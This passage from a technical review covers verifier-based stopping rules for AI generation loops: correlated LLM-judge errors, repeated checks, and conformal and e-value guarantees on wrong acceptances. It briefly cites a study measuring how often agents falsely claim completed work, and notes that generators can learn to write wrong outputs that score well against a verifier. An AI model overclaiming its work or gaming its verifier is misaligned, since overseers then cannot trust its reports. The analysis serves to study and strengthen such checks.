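When every incorrect output has the same α, mₖ equals Fᵏ and the checks are independent in the ordinary sense. If α varies at all, mₖ is larger than Fᵏ for k ≥ 2.

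This happens because outputs with a low α drop out at the first checks, so those that remain have a higher α on average and are more likely to pass the next check. An incorrect output that has passed the first k checks passes check k + 1 with probability mₖ₊₁/mₖ, which rises with k. Han's main example uses a base rate of 50%, an average α of 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same incorrect output.

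| Check | Chance that a surviving incorrect output passes it | Wrong stops if errors were independent | Wrong stops with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 62% | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 74% | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Assuming independence understates the share of wrong stops 20-fold at five checks and about 3,000-fold at ten. To get that share below 1%, a developer who assumed independence would plan for four checks but would need 15 according to the formula. Han chose a beta distribution for α and tested the theory on simulated verdicts, so the table shows how badly the independence assumption can fail, but real verifiers could do better or worse.

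In this example precision still approaches 100%, though slowly. A true blind spot sets a lower ceiling. If the checks accept a share w of incorrect outputs every time, mₖ cannot fall below w, so precision cannot exceed

π / (π + (1 − π)w)

With π = 0.2 and w = 5%, the ceiling is 83%. Any number of checks can multiply the odds by at most 1/w, which is 20 here. Two independent checks, each with a ratio of 4, would multiply them by 16.

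### When another check does harm

That ceiling ignores false rejections. Real verifiers reject some correct outputs, and they reject certain kinds, such as valid but unidiomatic code, more than others. Han therefore gives each correct output its own true-accept rate β as well, which changes the precision after k checks to

πE[βᵏ] / (πE[βᵏ] + (1 − π)E[αᵏ])

Another check raises precision only if it accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than incorrect ones, among the outputs that have passed every earlier check. For the first check, this means that T is greater than F. For later checks, this condition can fail even when T is well above F on average.

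Han's second example keeps the same incorrect outputs but has the verifier accept correct ones only 67% of the time on average. Precision is 69% with one check and peaks at 79% with five. It then drops to 75% with ten checks and 62% with 20, whereas the independence formula predicts over 99.9% for both. In the long run, precision depends on the rare correct and incorrect outputs that nearly always pass. If the correct ones are rarer, further checks will eventually eliminate correct outputs faster than incorrect ones.

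This matters just as much for systems that draw a new output after each rejection, though Han suggests it matters less because a false rejection then only requires extra draws. After the checks reject a correct output, the next output to pass may be incorrect. Threshold stopping returns a random pick from the outputs that pass, so the formula with both rates applies to it in full.

### How correlated are real verifiers?

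For two verifiers with the same false-accept rate F, the correlation ρ between their false acceptances determines how many incorrect outputs get past both:

share accepted by both = F² + ρF(1 − F)

The table applies this to the running example, assuming the verifiers reject correct outputs independently. The blind-spot example corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

| Correlation | Incorrect outputs that pass both | Stop precision |
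|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 71% |

Han points to one measurement on real models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

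effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

At this correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous agreement is the closest match in this experiment to a rule that requires every verifier to accept. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply.

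Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But Kohli estimates that difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explains only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer judges on choosing the better of two responses. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for this task, and includes Kohli's panel for comparison.

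| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

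The most accurate judges had the most similar errors. GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item barely changed the correlation between frontier judges.

These correlations are only a rough guide to how often two verifiers falsely accept the same output, because they cover every kind of error and come from choosing between two responses rather than accepting or rejecting one. An average correlation can also hide how errors are distributed across judges. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the average can fall while the panel's decisions get worse.

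*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of verifiers by how closely related they were. Error overlap was 0.78 for repeated calls to the same model, 0.54 for variants of one family and 0.32 for different families. As overlap fell, the gain from the extra call rose from 0.013 to 0.046 to 0.091 on the paper's measure of added information. One would expect this order, but the evidence is weak because much of the study uses artificially corrupted verdicts, and two other measures of association in the same comparison, phi and kappa, are highest for different families.

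### Requiring several approvals from one model

The simplest extra check is another call to the same verifier, which can only help if the verdict sometimes changes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether agents had admitted to leaving work incomplete, repeating the judgment eight times for each of 774 runs. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of the runs, which leaves a second call little chance to correct the first.

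Some systems nevertheless rely on repeated approvals. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes one for olympiad proofs. A model writes a solution, reviews it, and then, acting as the verifier, lists any errors and gaps. It revises the proof in response, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks. With each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked its best solution out of 32.

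Huang and Yang argue that if the verifier misses a serious error once, a few more runs will very likely catch it. This is reasonable for errors with a low or moderate α, but not for a blind spot. They judge the verifier's reliability from experience and report no error rates, so one cannot tell from their result how much the five-check rule contributed.

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) used a similar rule to write mathematics questions for Vietnamese school exams. A draft must pass three checks in a row. Any failure sends it back for revision and resets the count, and the system gives up after three revisions. The same model writes, checks and revises the questions. In one case the verifier rejected a question about the slope of a curve three times, twice because the official answer was wrong and once because the answer left out a second solution. The verifier then approved the fourth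 version three times.

With each of the two models tested, the system accepted drafts for 47 of the 50 questions requested. Teachers applying a strict standard judged at most 56.8% of the drafts ready for use. This standard covers more than correctness, and many of the defects were in formatting or missing solution steps. The verifier's instructions covered formatting and required every step to be justified, yet drafts with these defects passed three checks in a row. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a version with a single check, so the benefit of the other two is unknown.

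In both systems a failed check leads to a revision. Restarting the count on an unchanged output would defeat the purpose of the rule, because a wrong output would get repeated chances to pass. A wrong output with a 30% chance of passing each independent check has a 2.7% chance of passing the first three, but a 31% chance of passing three in a row at some point within 20 checks.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested extra checks on 1,000 human-graded, olympiad-level solutions. With one check, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct solutions and about 34% of the incorrect ones. They then had it check the whole solution, each half and each quarter, up to seven checks in all, and rejected the solution if any check found an error. It then accepted 85% of the correct solutions and 18% of the incorrect ones, which raised T/F from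 2.7 to 4.6. If one solution in five were correct, stop precision would rise from 40% to 54%.

Seven independent checks of the whole proof would have accepted only 55% of correct solutions and 0.05% of incorrect ones. The comparison is rough, since most of the actual checks covered only part of the proof, but it suggests that errors were strongly correlated for both correct and incorrect solutions. Some of the apparent loss of correct solutions came from labeling errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 solutions that GPT-5-mini had rejected despite a "correct" label and found that ten contained critical errors the graders had missed.

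Majority voting is a more lenient way to combine verdicts and can increase false acceptances. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, the figure would have been about 15%. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the false-accept rate from 51% to 53% and the true-accept rate from 93% to 96%, which left precision about the same. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, the same change cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. Majority voting lowers precision whenever it raises the false-accept rate by a larger factor than the true-accept rate.

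### Estimating the correlation

A developer can measure the correlation for a particular generator and verifier. Han's procedure has three steps.

1. Use an oracle to collect incorrect outputs from the generator that the system will use.
2. Run the verifier R times on each one, with enough randomness for its verdict to vary, and count the acceptances X.
3. Estimate each moment mₖ, for k up to R, by averaging C(X, k)/C(R, k) over the outputs, where C(X, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from X.

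The correlation between two verdicts is then

ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

Two verdicts per output are enough to estimate m₁, m₂ and ρ. Suppose the verifier judges 1,000 incorrect outputs twice, accepting 53 both times and 94 once. Then m₁ is 0.1, m₂ is 0.053 and ρ is 0.48. If the verdicts were independent, it would have accepted only about ten twice. Repeating this with correct outputs shows whether extra checks would eventually reject too many of them.

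The outputs have to be the generator's own mistakes, as when measuring F. Han cites Tsui (2025), who found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate than the correlation. In one simulation, Han compared a verifier that always accepted 10% of incorrect outputs with one that accepted the same 10% with a probability of 0.97. At a base rate of 50%, the ceiling is 91% for the first and 100% for the second. The two could hardly be distinguished with five verdicts per output, but they could with 50. The difference is negligible for a system with only two or three checks.

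*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a closely related model to repeated verdicts from real judges. Its test data come from VerifyBench, where people labelled whether each response agrees with a reference answer.

Han's theory treats all the checks as interchangeable, so it suits repeated calls to one model better than a pair of different verifiers. For a pair, there is a more direct test. Take outputs that the first verifier accepted, label them with an oracle, and run the second verifier on them. The odds that an accepted output is correct improve by the factor

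(share of correct ones that the second accepts) / (share of incorrect ones that the second accepts)

In the running example, reaching 90% precision requires the second verifier to accept correct outputs at least 4 times as often as it accepts the first verifier's false acceptances. If it accepts 90% of the correct outputs, it can accept at most 22.5% of those false acceptances. This calculation needs no assumption about correlation.

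### What makes a second verifier different enough?

Choosing a second verifier from another company does not guarantee that its errors will differ from the first's. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges from the same provider. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a large Qwen model and a Gemma model were more similar (0.78, where 1 is complete agreement) than those of two Qwen models of different sizes (0.52). Using Gemma instead of the Qwen model as the auditor did not reliably improve the results.

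A second verifier may not help even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Shared training data may explain this, but all the judges may also have read the grading rules too literally or been unaware of the same unwritten conventions.

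Lu and colleagues found more false acceptances when two models produced similar solutions, even if the models came from different families. Similarity in how models solve problems therefore seems to be a better guide to how much a second verifier adds than who made them. Verifiers from other families helped most with the strong reasoning models that gained least from checking their own answers.

A weaker second verifier can add as much precision as a stronger one if its errors are less correlated with the first verifier's. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. In the running example, a second verifier that is as accurate as the first, with an error correlation of 0.56, gives a precision of 77%. One that accepts 66% of correct outputs and 34% of incorrect ones, with a correlation of 0.07, also gives 77%, though the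 average search takes 6.5 draws instead of 4.8. This benefit does not extend to every way of combining verdicts. In a majority vote, adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, but the three best frontier judges were still more accurate than all eleven together.

Another option is to keep the model but change what it checks. Having it solve the problem again is often not enough. In *Verification Mirage*, models that answered a medical image question again, without seeing their earlier wrong answer, gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Having them look for one visual detail that would settle the question worked better, but it revoked 24% of false acceptances and 12% of true ones. By the formula for a pair of checks, this improves the odds that an accepted answer is correct by a factor of only 1.16.

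Checking long proofs in parts has produced larger gains. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write and revise proofs for the 2025 olympiad problems until they passed verification. The final solutions earned 17 of 42 points with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 points with checks of progressively smaller parts, which also used a quarter fewer tokens. The comparison covered only one set of six problems.

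Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then check each module separately. On research papers with known errors, checking by module found considerably more of the errors than repeated checks of the original text and raised fewer false alarms. On competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the errors, and the main benefit of checking by module was fewer false alarms.

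Even verifiers with independent blind spots miss some errors when combined. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four such verifiers, with any one able to reject an output. Together they reduced the blind-spot rate from 76% to 40%. The rate would ideally have fallen to 24%, but the verifiers also accepted some incorrect outputs outside their blind spots. The lowest error rate the system could reach fell from 25% to 14%, with four verifier calls per query.

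## Can a stopping rule guarantee a limit on wrong acceptances?

A stopping rule can guarantee a limit on wrong acceptances if the developer has enough labelled records of past searches. The limit usually covers all searches, including those that return nothing, so a rule that returns a wrong answer in at most 10% of searches can still be wrong half of the times it returns an answer. By contrast, attempt limits based on how much harm an error does, and the repair rule VRR-Stop, weigh expected gains against losses and don't guarantee any error rate.

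### Why a safe threshold fails over many draws

If 10% of incorrect outputs reach the threshold, the chance of a false acceptance is at most 10% for a single output. On a problem the generator cannot solve, the chance of accepting an incorrect output within 50 independent draws is 99.5%. To keep that chance at 10% over the whole search, only about 0.2% of incorrect outputs can reach the threshold.

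Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, raised the threshold with the number of draws and let the search return nothing. Most reward models learn from raters who pick the better of two outputs, so their scores rank outputs but do not show which ones are good enough. Rho and Lee let the rater reject every output. In their model, the probability that a rater picks output i is

exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ))

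where R is an output's score and the 1 stands for rejecting them all. A score above 0 means that raters would usually prefer the output to nothing.

The search draws outputs in batches and checks the best one so far after each batch. To set the thresholds, Rho and Lee collected scores on hard prompts, where the generator almost never produced an output that scored above 0. If G(r) is the share of these scores at or below r, the threshold τ after N draws solves

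G(τ)ᴺ = G(0)

On such prompts, the best of N outputs is then as likely to pass as a single output is to score above 0. If 2% of single outputs score above 0, only 0.06% of single outputs can reach the threshold for 32 draws.

An experiment tested this with a 270-million-parameter generator that continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier that stood in for the raters. The threshold rose from 0.26 for 4 draws to 0.75 for 32. Taking the best of 32 and accepting any score above 0 let through 210 unacceptable outputs. Two batches of 16 with the stricter thresholds let through 63, but the share of acceptable outputs that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%.

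This improves reliability but doesn't guarantee a limit on wrong acceptances. The formula assumes independent draws, and Rho and Lee used the reward model's scores to decide which prompts were hard. That leaves out the most dangerous prompts, where the reward model overrates many bad outputs.

### Measuring evidence with e-values

In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (October 2026), Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut dropped the assumption of independent draws and let the generator use every earlier score and comment when it writes its next output. Their rule uses *e-values*, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 when the output is incorrect. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the output is correct. At most one incorrect output in 500 can have an e-value of 500 or more, because otherwise these outputs alone would push the average above 1.

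For a verifier that only passes or fails outputs, the best e-value for a pass is the ratio T/F. In the running example (π = 0.2, T = 0.9, F = 0.1), a pass has an e-value of 9 and a failure has an e-value of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Incorrect outputs pass 10% of the time, so their average e-value is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.9) = 1.

In practice nobody knows these rates exactly, and an e-value calculated from estimated rates could average more than 1. Hegazy and colleagues avoid this by comparing the new output with labelled outputs from past runs. A run is one complete search, and each round of it produces one output. Their method judges the output at round t in four steps.

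1. Collect the outputs from round t of the past runs that the oracle marked as incorrect. Call their number n.
2. Add the new output to this group, which makes n + 1.
3. For each member of the group, estimate a likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more common its recent scores are among correct outputs than among incorrect ones.
4. Divide the new output's L by the total for the group, and multiply by n + 1.

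Suppose four past incorrect outputs have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the new output has a ratio of 6. The total is 10, so the e-value is 5 × 6/10 = 3. If the new output is also incorrect, it was equally likely to have any of the five ratios, so its e-value was equally likely to be any of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, which average 1. The average is 1 however badly the method estimates the ratios, but bad estimates make the e-values less useful for finding correct outputs.

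Comparing an output with incorrect outputs from the same round of past runs accounts for the generator's adaptation to feedback. The incorrect outputs from round 30 came from a generator that had already received 29 rounds of feedback. If the generator has learned by then to write wrong answers that score well, those past outputs also have high scores, so a high score no longer produces a large e-value.

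### Spreading the error budget over the rounds

The rule gives each round a share of the total error limit α. If round t gets a share γ, and the shares add up to 1, then the first acceptance at that round requires an e-value of at least

1 / (αγ)

With 50 equal rounds and a limit of 10%, this is 1/(0.1 × 0.02) = 500. The chance of a false acceptance is at most 1 in 500 in each round. Adding these chances over 50 rounds gives an upper bound of 10% on the chance of any false acceptance, whether or not the rounds depend on one another.

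The rounds need not get equal shares of the budget. If the first five rounds get half of it, accepting an output in one of them requires an e-value of only 100, but accepting one in any of the other 45 rounds requires 900. The rule can also accept several outputs at once, which lowers the e-value each one needs. With equal shares, two outputs accepted together need e-values of 250 each, and ten need 50 each. The guarantee then limits the expected proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong.

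An e-value of 500 is very hard to reach. A pass in the running example is worth 9, and a pass/fail verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs would have to accept fewer than 0.2% of incorrect ones to reach 500. An e-value built in this way also cannot exceed n + 1, where n is the number of past runs. With 100 past runs, it cannot exceed 101, so no output could pass on its own.

### Relaxing the thresholds

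Hegazy and colleagues therefore multiply every round's share by a number λ. If λ is 10, the first acceptance needs an e-value of 50 instead of 500. But the shares now add up to 10 instead of 1, so the argument above no longer limits the error. They have to use a second set of labelled runs to verify that the looser rule is safe.

The usual method, conformal risk control, replays each of these runs with the stopping rule at several values of λ. A run's error is the share of its accepted outputs that were wrong, taken at the worst point up to the stop, or zero if it accepted nothing. The method chooses the largest λ for which

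(sum of the errors + 1) / (number of runs + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 covers the worst possible result for the new run. With 500 runs, one accepted output per run and a limit of 10%, at most 49 runs can end in a false acceptance.

This is valid only if loosening the rule never reduces a run's error, but here it can. A strict rule might reject a correct output at round 5 and accept a wrong one at round 20, while a looser rule would have stopped at round 5 with the correct output. Hegazy and colleagues handle this by calibrating a set of λ values together. Starting from the loosest, they add a value to the set if the average error stays within the limit when they score each run by its worst error over the whole set. They use the loosest value that would belong to the set whatever happened in the new run. If no value qualifies, the rule accepts nothing.

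After this step, the limit no longer depends on the e-values being valid. The proof requires only that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and it would hold for any other score calculated in the same way. Good e-values still help the rule find correct outputs within the limit.

### Two tests

The first test used simulated data. Each run had ten points on a circle, one of which was the hidden target, and an output was correct if it was closer to the target than to any other point. At first the verifier gave a bonus to outputs near the target, but over 50 rounds the bonus moved to a neighbouring point. The generator followed the scores, so it could move to the wrong point while its scores stayed high.

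Hegazy and colleagues used 100 runs to build the e-values, 500 to calibrate λ and 350 to test the rule, and repeated the experiment 20 times. With a limit of 10%, the average error was 8.2%. Without calibration it was far below the limit, as expected when no output could pass on its own. A simpler calibration method, which counts each run's worst error at the chosen λ or any stricter one, gave 8.5%, so the more elaborate method made little difference at this limit. These averages include runs that accepted nothing, and Hegazy and colleagues do not report how many runs stopped, so the share of stops that were wrong is unknown.

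The second test was to design a protein around a fixed fragment, called a motif, whose shape had to be preserved. Two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, each produced eight structures per round for 30 rounds. Another model generated eight amino-acid sequences for each structure. ESMFold, a fast model that predicts how a sequence folds, then checked whether each sequence would produce the intended shape. The best-scoring of these 64 candidates became the round's output, and half of the next round's structures started from a partly finished version of it.

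The oracle was AlphaFold 3, a more compute-intensive structure predictor. An output counted as correct if AlphaFold 3 predicted the intended shape closely enough and with enough confidence. Each generator had 300 labelled runs. Hegazy and colleagues tested the rule on one run at a time, using 199 of the others to build the e-values and the remaining 100 to calibrate λ.

The tests used limits from 5% to 20%. Both the average error and the number of designs returned rose with the limit. Letting a search collect five or ten designs instead of one returned more designs without raising the error much. The evidence is narrow because the 300 runs per generator covered only ten motifs, each with 30 different lengths for the surrounding protein. Each test run therefore had close relatives among the calibration runs. Because AlphaFold 3 is a model, the tests also do not show whether the proteins would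 fold correctly in a laboratory.

### Wrong runs and wrong stops

The guarantee limits the share of runs that end in a wrong acceptance. The share of stops that are wrong can be much higher, because runs that return nothing count as error-free. If each run returns at most one output,

share of runs that end wrongly = share of runs that stop × share of stops that are wrong

With a limit of 10%, the worst cases are as follows.

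| Share of runs that stop | Highest possible share of wrong stops |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or less | 100% |

A result close to the last row is possible even with the strict threshold of 500. Suppose only one output in 5,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 0.18% of incorrect ones, so that a pass has an e-value of 500. Over 50 rounds, about 9% of runs stop. Ten incorrect outputs pass for each correct one, so 91% of the stops are wrong even though the limit on wrong acceptances still holds.

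A company that runs a million searches and pays for each wrong result may care about the share of all runs that end in a wrong acceptance, but someone who receives one answer needs to know how often returned answers are wrong. A developer can estimate the second rate by applying the finished rule to fresh labelled runs and counting errors only among the runs that stopped.

The same question arises for *conformal* methods, which use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) described an early application to repeated sampling in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their procedure adds outputs to a set, leaves out poor ones and near-duplicates, and stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. They calibrate all three thresholds (for quality, similarity and set confidence) so that, for example, at least 90% of sets contain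 an acceptable answer.

This is useful to a radiologist who can read several draft reports and choose one, but it gives little information about whether any single draft is correct. A set of five meets the standard even if four are wrong, as long as the fifth is acceptable. Adding an output to the set never removes an acceptable answer, whereas each extra draw in threshold stopping is another chance to accept a wrong one.

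*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) returned to single answers. Its method samples from the generator's outputs that score above a calibrated threshold, which gives the same distribution as threshold stopping. It also allows abstention, in effect giving the search a fixed probability β of giving up at each draw. If β is 5% and half of the generator's outputs pass, 10% of searches end in abstention. If only 1% of outputs pass, 84% of searches do.

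An abstention counts as error-free, so this guarantee also covers all prompts, not just the answered ones. Choosing a small β allows more answers but lowers the error limit that the calibration has to meet. In the simplest version, the calibration subtracts 1/(β(n + 1)) from the limit, where n is the number of calibration prompts. With β at 5% and 500 prompts, this reduces a 10% limit to about 6%.

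### Limiting the share of accepted answers that are wrong

Balaji studied guarantees of the more demanding kind, which limit the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The method counts the errors among labelled outputs above a candidate threshold and tests whether so few would be likely if the true error rate were above the limit. With a 10% limit, 90% confidence and 20 candidate thresholds, a threshold needs at least 51 labelled outputs above it, all correct. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 51 correct outputs in a row would be 0.9⁵¹, or 0.46%, just under the 0.5% allowed for each of the 20 thresholds. If 5% of the outputs above the threshold are wrong, the method needs about 195 labelled outputs above it.

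With too few labels, the method usually finds no threshold and accepts nothing, which recreates the problem of empty runs at a higher level. The 90% confidence applies to all the sets of labels a developer might collect, including those that yield no threshold. If a fraction P of the sets yield one, the chance that a given threshold exceeds the limit can be as high as 10% divided by P. In one of Balaji's simulations, only 0.5% of the sets yielded a threshold, and 52% of those thresholds exceeded the limit. Most exceeded it only slightly, typically by 4% to 12% of the limit. In a more favourable simulation, 56% of the sets yielded a threshold, and only 0.3% of those thresholds exceeded the limit.

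Balaji also found a more efficient way to use the labels. This method tests the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with one that has enough outputs above it to pass, instead of dividing the allowed chance of failure among all 20. On school mathematics problems, with the error limit set at three quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, this raised the average share of outputs accepted from 5% to 16%.

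These guarantees apply to single outputs. To get one for complete searches, a developer would need to label the answers that the searches return, because those answers come more often from hard problems. With one threshold fixed in advance, 22 correct answers out of 22 labeled would show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of all returned answers are wrong.

Even a perfect rule has to withhold some answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share μ of answers is wrong and the limit is α, the share withheld must be at least

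(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the running example, 31% of first accepted answers are wrong. Reducing that to 10% requires withholding at least 23% of first accepted answers, and 23% is enough only if every withheld answer is wrong. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions that Kotte's models answered wrongly 80% of the time, the minimum was 78%. These minimums apply to a rule that decides whether to release a given answer. A search that keeps drawing after a rejection can replace a withheld answer with a better one.

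### Labelled runs that resemble deployment

The e-value rule needs complete past runs with an oracle label for every round. The protein test used 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions per generator, and the simulated test needed 30,000 labels for each repetition, not counting the test runs. The new run must also come from the same source as the past ones. The generator can adapt in any way within a run, but if the developer changes the generator, the verifier or the mix of problems, the old runs no longer support the guarantee.

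The same condition applies to the other conformal methods. Kotte broke it by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another where the model's error rate was above the limit. The error rate among returned answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold during use did not fix this, although it helped when the data changed gradually. A separate monitor, which saw the correct answer to every question, approved none of the 16 transfers. A developer who moves a rule to new problems therefore needs some new labels, at least to detect when the rule should not be used.

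### Two thresholds with a costly check between them

A developer can consult the oracle during the search instead of labelling past runs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with two thresholds. The policy accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to the oracle, whose verdict is final.

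If the verifier's score is calibrated, the best way to use it is to accept outputs with high scores, reject those with low scores, and run a full check on the rest. Suppose a full check carries a loss of 1 and each kind of mistake a loss of 10. Accepting an output with score w has an expected loss of 10(1 − w), and rejecting it has an expected loss of 10w. The full check therefore has the lowest expected loss for scores between 0.1 and 0.9. A verifier whose scores fall mostly in this range avoids few full checks, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

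The policy needs no calibrated score or past runs, because it adjusts its thresholds as it goes. It normally accepts outputs above the upper threshold without finding out whether they are correct, so if that threshold were too low, wrong outputs could pass indefinitely without anyone noticing. Kiyani and colleagues therefore send a small random share of these outputs to the check that determines correctness. The threshold rises when this check finds an incorrect output above it, and falls by a smaller amount when the check finds one below it. The two movements balance when the target share of incorrect outputs lies above the threshold. Findings from random audits get more weight, in proportion to how rare the audits are.

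The target applies to a false-accept rate, like F: the share of incorrect outputs that the policy accepts without the costly check. The share of acceptances that are wrong therefore depends on the base rate. If the policy accepts 15% of incorrect outputs and 85% of correct ones, 15% of acceptances are wrong when half of all outputs are correct, but 41% are wrong when only a fifth are correct. To keep that share to 10% in the second case, the target would have to be 2.4%.

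The proof also allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as incorrect outputs accumulate. With an audit rate of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and 90% confidence, this margin is 32 percentage points after 1,000 incorrect outputs and under 3 points after 100,000. In experiments, the error rates settled near the 15% target much sooner than the proof guarantees.

On small sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the oracle solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.3 oracle checks per puzzle. The two-threshold policy solved 43.1% with 2.9 oracle checks, and the noisy verifier alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the policy drew complete solutions until it accepted one, it saved fewer checks. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 oracle checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks for the oracle alone.

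*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the policy to a pool of verifiers that need little compute. This version learns which verifier to use as the problems change, and keeps separate thresholds for each verifier. The paper tests it with two small Qwen models as verifiers on streams that alternate between easy and hard problems. The table shows the share of incorrect answers that each policy accepted, against a target of 20%.

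| Dataset | Smaller verifier alone | Larger verifier alone | Both in a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77% | 58% | 16% |
| ZebraLogic | 56% | 84% | 18% |
| TriviaQA | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 48% | 26% | 14% |

The single-verifier policies missed the target on every dataset. This is consistent with the proof, which allows a wide margin for streams this short (none had more than 3,000 answers). Over a few hundred problems, then, the error rate can be far from the target.

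The pool's advantage may not come only from having two verifiers. The pooled policy also used agreement among the generator's five answers to each problem as a second signal of correctness, and on MATH the verifiers' own scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The policies also differ in what they do when a random check finds that a high-scoring answer is wrong. The original policy of Kiyani and colleagues rejects the answer, while the pooled policy adjusts the threshold and still accepts it.
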